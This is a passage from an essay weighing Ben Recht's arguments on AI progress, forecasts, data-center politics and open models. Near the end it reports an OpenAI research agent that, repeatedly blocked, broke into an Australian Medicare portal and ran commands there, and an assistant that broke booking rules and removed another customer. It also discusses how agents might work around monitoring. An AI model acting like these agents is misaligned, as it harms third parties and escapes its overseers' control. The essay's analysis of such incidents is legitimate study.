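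Recht asked ChatGPT to explain the paper and learned that the new algorithm runs exhaustive search unless the number of variables in the formula is at least a 1 followed by 10²⁵ zeros. The universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever write down a formula that long. Computer scientists call such algorithms *galactic*. Recht blames the habit of judging an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. Jack Edmonds proposed this standard in 1965 but warned against applying it too rigidly.

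The new Fourier transform has a milder version of this problem. The transform splits a signal into frequencies, and MRI scanners and mobile phones depend on it. The usual method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the minimum, in the standard theoretical model, is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root about 4.5, so the best possible saving is roughly 4.5-fold, which extra overhead could easily cancel out. To double the saving, *n* would have to be about 10²⁴. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls the first of OpenAI's improvements faster in a "VERY theoretical sense".

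Recht is right that these algorithms won't speed up anyone's computer. But running time measures how useful an algorithm is, not how hard it was to find. That difficulty matters most for judging whether language models are becoming more capable, and specialists find the results astonishing by that measure.

Not every result is galactic, however. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies the word to most of the recent discoveries "but not all". He mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures, that would let a very well-funded attacker break some existing systems. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. They withheld the methods, but both companies brought forward their move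 to newer standards, which they wouldn't need to do if the attacks took longer than the age of the universe.

### Progress or spending?

Exponential growth can come from exponential spending. A factory that doubles its number of machines every year will double its output every year, even if the machines never improve. AI companies have been increasing their computing power at a roughly similar pace. If that were the whole explanation, the rise in AI capability would only reflect how much investors had spent, and it would level off when they stopped spending.

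FrontierMath can't settle this, because the newer model may have used much more computing power than the older one. A better test is how the price of reaching a fixed score changes. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop. More spending alone can't explain that drop, so the technology must be improving too.

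The objection remains, because companies also spend heavily on finding the savings, and some savings depend on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then come from bigger computers, and would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in between. He wants them to publish the data needed to check this.

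The strongest evidence that AI itself now contributes to AI research is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which drew on three months inside the company. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is evidence against the idea that coding agents are only a convenience for programmers. Recht credits Anthropic with much of the work of "completely remaking software engineering", and calls the agents an "awesome achievement". But METR's finding covers well-defined tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. OpenAI reported that its heaviest users among researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. This popular statistic is weaker evidence because it measures spending.

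### Patel's case for 2030

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. Developments in mathematics changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

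Patel starts from the same limitation as Recht. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours without these abilities. He then argues that the limitation matters less in AI research, because AI companies want a training recipe that works and don't much care about the theory behind it. Mathematicians want new concepts, and settling conjectures gives them only part of that.

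Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already had its main ingredient, a technique called attention, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knows every neighbouring field might find many such missed opportunities. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in a single year as there is between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

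A reader who uses AI at work objected that he sees nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor". He thinks skill at AI research alone would be enough, because that research would produce systems that can do the rest. His concession fits Recht's description of the industry rather well, since companies that prize optimization have built machines that do best where there is a score to optimize.

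Another critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't game. Patel offers several measures: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also answers the worry that progress depends on human experts to supply data. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

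These measures are sensible, but some take a lot of computing power to use, and here the analogy with mathematics is weakest. A computer can check a finished proof directly, but checking a training recipe requires training a model, and Davidson's example shows why a small one may not be enough. A design that would quadruple efficiency at full scale might show only a 10% improvement in a small test, and an automated researcher could easily discard it. AI may have thousands of good ideas and still have to wait for computing power to test them. That makes Patel's dates look too early, though it is no reason to think the process won't work.

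### Slower forecasts

Some people think AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. It cites results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The same model could therefore pass or fail a test of "general intelligence" depending on which software the examiners used, which fits Dick's history of shifting definitions.

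The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panels estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, assuming this happens this century. Their median dates were later than Erdil's, at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

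The gap between the panels and Patel is wider than the difference in dates, because Patel expects AI to match the *best* experts, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The panels' dates are probably too late, because they answered in April and May, before the summer's and autumn's results, and Todd found that superforecasters have a record of underestimating AI. But the question covers every such occupation, including those where nobody can easily score the work, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about those.

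Someone can also doubt that language models will lead to AGI and still worry about AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm in the brain that is different from language models and more powerful. He works on AI safety because someone might discover how to build that algorithm. If he is right, language models could stop improving at "Super Stack Overflow" and people could still build superintelligence another way.

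## Which harms matter now, and what Recht would build

Recht criticized the reliability of machine learning long before he wrote about doom. At the field's main conference in December 2017, he and Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, won an award for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Rahimi gave the talk, which they had written together, and said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had discovered useful things, such as better ways to make glass. Alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing app, he said, but engineers were starting to build machine learning into health care and public debate, and he wanted those systems to rest on knowledge that people can verify.

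One of his examples was batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network. Almost everyone used it because it made training faster. The usual explanation was that it reduced "internal covariate shift", a term Rahimi complained nobody had properly defined. In 2018 MIT researchers tested the explanation by adding noise that made the shift worse, and the networks still trained well.

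Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's AI laboratory, replied publicly within days that the charge of alchemy was insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers often build things before anyone can explain them, as they did with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He thought the demand for theory was dangerous because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked.

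LeCun has been right about capability, since researchers would not have built language models if they had waited for a theory of them. But Rahimi and Recht had asked for simple experiments as well as theorems, and the MIT test suggests that such experiments needn't slow anyone down much. The steam engine is also a mixed example, since many early boilers exploded.

In his research on control, Recht turns the demand for rigour into a method. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), his survey of programs that learn by trial and error, uses a simplified data center as an example. A program has to keep several servers near a target temperature without spending too much on cooling. Without cooling, each server's distance from the target grows by 1% per time step, so it doubles in about 70 steps. The program isn't given this growth factor of 1.01 and has to estimate it from noisy measurements.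 An estimate of 0.95, say, would imply that the server cools by itself. To save money, the program would then use very little cooling, and the real server could slowly overheat.

Recht's remedy, developed with Sarah Dean and other colleagues, is to also estimate how wrong the model might be. If the true factor could be anything from 0.95 to 1.03, the program must choose a cooling rule that works across that range. The rule will waste some electricity if the server turns out to be easy to cool. If the data are too poor to find such a rule, the engineers learn this before they switch anything on. The guarantee covers simple systems with a known margin of error, and nobody can calculate such a margin for a language-model agent that browses the internet. Engineers can still find out how badly a system might fail before they give it control of anything.

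### The companies' power

By 2026, Recht was writing more about the companies that own the algorithms than about the algorithms themselves. In *The Reverent in the Right*, he calls the people at Anthropic "obscenely rich and dangerously powerful" and accuses them of using lawyers to steer policy. In *Less Popular Than Coal* (2026), he says that the industry's leaders have embraced the Trump administration, and that growth from AI props up the stock market but benefits few people.

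He also objects to secrecy about training data. In *The World Is Something We Make* (2026), he calls illegally acquired training data the "original sin" of language models. The companies say their use of it is legal, but they won't disclose what they used, so Recht thinks they don't believe their own claim. That inference is weak, because a company that expects to win a lawsuit may still want to avoid one, and may not want rivals to copy its choice of data. The secrecy does harm whatever the motive, since outsiders can't check, for instance, whether a test's questions were in a model's training data.

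Recht also complains about what the software does to its users. He describes knowledge workers, including AI's biggest boosters, who get caught in "productivity doom loops" while managing swarms of agents. He offers no figures, so this is best taken as an observation about people he knows.

None of these harms depends on a forecast, which strengthens Recht's argument. But present harms aren't necessarily larger than future ones, and the two are connected. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, it matters a great deal that a few companies can decide to build it without asking anyone else.

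### What voters rejected

Data centers have given the public something to vote on. The title of *Less Popular Than Coal* comes from a summer poll in which people said they would rather have a coal plant in their backyard than a data center. Recht published the post on 4 November, the day after the midterm elections. He wrote that nearly fifty ballot measures had dealt with data centers and that all of them seemed to have gone against construction. He thought voters might dislike the buildings themselves, which he calls gross, gigantic and noisy, but he thinks a data center is also a "big, ugly, legible signal" of an unpopular industry. He concluded that Americans "*hate* AI".

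He was almost right about the results. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, reports one exception. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments. Six local votes earlier in the year had all favoured limits too. The combined total is 46 out of 47, which may be where "nearly fifty" comes from.

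On 3 November voters passed 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that favoured them. The results are lopsided, but they aren't a national sample. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, four of them in one city, and such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a site. Nine of the measures were non-binding.

Andy Masley, a blogger who is worried about dangerous AI, had argued in August that the backlash is mostly about data centers. In May, Gallup had asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. It classed 14% as having negative views of AI and 13% as having specific concerns about AI, but didn't say how much the groups overlapped, so between 14% and 27% mentioned AI. Opposition also grew much faster than distrust of AI. In August 2025, registered voters were evenly split on having a data center nearby,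 and by the following May they opposed it 71% to 21%. Over the same period, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed. Masley thinks the cause is years of news stories about water and electricity, some badly misleading.

Masley also argues that people aren't trying to punish big technology companies, because only 5% strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular. This argument is weaker against Recht, who is mainly writing about Anthropic and OpenAI. Masley reports that people like AI data centers less than traditional ones, and thinks this could be because they dislike AI or because they know the new buildings are much larger.

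Pew found in April that living near a data center has little effect on people's opinion of data centers, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). This fits Masley's explanation, because people everywhere read the same news. In *Note on Masley's "I think the data center backlash..."* (2026), Caulfield mostly agrees with Masley, but suspects that data centers get so much coverage partly because AI already affects the working lives of reporters, academics and influencers.

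Masley has the stronger argument. The votes are a serious problem for companies that need to build many data centers, and they support Recht's view that people can refuse the industry's plans. But they are poor evidence that Americans hate AI, let alone that they share his worries about concentrated power.

### A truly open model

Recht wants people to refuse, but also to build a *truly open* model, one whose weights, code, data and development process are all public. An open-weight model falls short of this, and he compares it to an .exe file, a program that anyone can run but whose maker hasn't explained how it works. He still recommends open-weight models as a source of cheap competition and thinks they are good enough for 99% of most people's work. He worries that developers won't trust them because the competitive ones, he says, are all Chinese. At least one candidate is American, the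 Inkling model that Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced in July.

Recht's case for openness relies on what the statistician David Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers agree on a task, share the data, and score every entry the same way. They also publish their code, so anyone can run the best entry, see why it works, and build on it. Recht traces this practice to work on reading handwritten digits at Bell Labs in the 1960s, and credits it with advances in image classification and in predicting protein structure, the second of which led to a Nobel Prize.

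He even suggests that "AI winters", the periods when progress and funding dried up, happen when people stop sharing tasks. The last few years don't fit this idea well, because the leading companies have become far more secretive while their models have improved faster than almost anyone predicted. These companies started from published research, including the transformer, so openness may well have been necessary to get this far. But a company with enough money doesn't need it for the next few years of progress.

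Recht knows of only two groups committed to full openness, Marin and Ai2. Ai2 is a nonprofit that publishes its models along with their code and training data. Ai2's *How Molmo 2's open release helped an MIT researcher rethink fish tracking* gives a small example of the benefits. The researcher, Kai Van Brunt, adapted a general video model to track salmon in sonar footage.

Marin conducts its training runs in public. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and posted the design, the data and a prediction of the results online. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the run was going "almost boringly well". An earlier run had ended within 1% of the training error that the team had predicted. This is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017, although a prediction of average error doesn't show how the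 finished model will behave.

Ion Stoica, a colleague of Recht's at Berkeley, says a large AI project needs people, data and computing power. Recht thinks there are plenty of willing people and that open projects can assemble data without stealing it, so computing power is the bottleneck. Rough estimates support his view. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Marin planned a run on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 25 times as many as its largest earlier runs. Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, needed over four times as many operations as Marin's planned run.

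Recht's solution is for many people to donate and share idle computing power. Marin's history suggests this is harder than it sounds. It trained an earlier model partly on spare chips that the owner could take back at any moment, with one full-time employee looking after the run. The training became unstable, and the team had to change the model's design and eventually move to a reserved block of chips. Marin has since written software to spread work across whatever machines are available, and it now has ten full-time staff. But the computing power for the 535-billion-parameter run came from a grant by the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori, so this alternative to concentrated wealth depends, for now, on a gift from someone who has profited greatly from the AI boom.

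A government could at least afford these amounts. Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* estimates that a strong open model would cost $100 million to $500 million over two years. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing.

Recht imagines an open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, and predicts that outsiders would learn within months to train it 1,000 times more efficiently. That timeline is optimistic. Even if training costs fell 13-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the fall in the price of using models, a 1,000-fold improvement would take about two years and eight months.

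### Releases that nobody can reverse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic discoveries are a real example of this objection, because secrecy gave people time to move to safer standards. If a project had developed the same models in public, strangers would have had the models, and perhaps the attacks, at the same time as defenders.

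Recht answers that openness lets everyone do "the safety auditing and science in the public square". Outsiders could study how a model works and find problems that its developer had missed or preferred not to mention. That would be valuable, since the public currently has to take the companies' word for a great deal. But auditing works differently for a model than for ordinary open software. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the developers fix it, and users install the fix because they want to be safe. Criminals who have downloaded a model that is good at breaking into computers will keep the old version, even if the developer fixes the problem in a new one.

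Recht dismisses the companies' reasons for secrecy as "specious arguments about capitalist competition and fantastical stories about sci-fi safety". That doesn't address misuse, which requires only a capable model and a person with bad intentions. His proposal to build a model as good as Opus 4.5 and publish it with its data and code is easier to defend. Opus 4.5 is a year old, and capable open-weight models are already available, so publishing a similar model would probably add little danger and a lot of knowledge. The same policy would be reckless for a model that can find new attacks on the internet's cryptography. How much to publish should therefore depend on what a model can do, and somebody has to test that before release.

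### The Medicare breach

Keeping a dangerous model secret doesn't contain it either. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, and it broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament.

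| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff notice the email |
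| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything, or given itself a way back in.

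Much of this looks like an ordinary engineering failure. A government server accepted instructions from strangers, and a human hacker could have exploited the same flaw. OpenAI gave an agent internet access without the safeguards its public models usually have, and took nearly two months to notice what had happened. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that Australia responded by telling departments to review their outdated computer systems. Recht seems to see such incidents this way. He doesn't mention Medicare in *Less Popular Than Coal*, but he accuses the big AI companies of "felonious cybercrimes all summer", blaming them rather than a rogue machine.

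The other reading starts from the fact that nobody told the agent to break in. When it was repeatedly blocked, it looked for ways around the blocks, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Albanese said it "Didn't accept no for an answer". MIRI expects this behaviour from any system good enough to finish long tasks, and the task here was harmless. In a similar but smaller case in August, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, cited the case as an example of goal misalignment.

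The breach is good evidence for MIRI's claim about obstacles and weak evidence for the rest of its argument. The agent seems to have been seeking spending data the whole time, and there is no sign that it hid from OpenAI, resisted a shutdown or tried to gain lasting power. The breach is still worrying, because a conventional program stops when it is denied access, while an agent may look for another way in. Engineers who deploy agents have to plan for that.

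Both readings support most of the same precautions. OpenAI could have enforced limits on the agent's access from outside the model, so that they held whatever the agent tried. It could also have watched the agent while it worked. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, a security researcher, who warns that if OpenAI can't see its own agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organizations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. The monitoring has to follow the whole sequence of actions. An expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* made this point about a separate incident in July, in which an agent found a vulnerability, obtained credentials and moved through several systems, and no single step would have revealed the danger.

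People who fear a loss of control would add that these measures may fail against a more capable agent, which might recognize the monitoring and work around it too. They would want limits on training such an agent. Someone who sees only bad engineering has less reason to support those limits.

Either way, the owner of a damaged system needs to learn of the damage quickly, and Recht's demand for openness would help with this. A duty to disclose incidents might have shortened Services Australia's exposure by weeks, though publishing the agent's weights would not have closed the hole in the portal. In November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into such risks. Under them, officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting rule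 and sets no start date.
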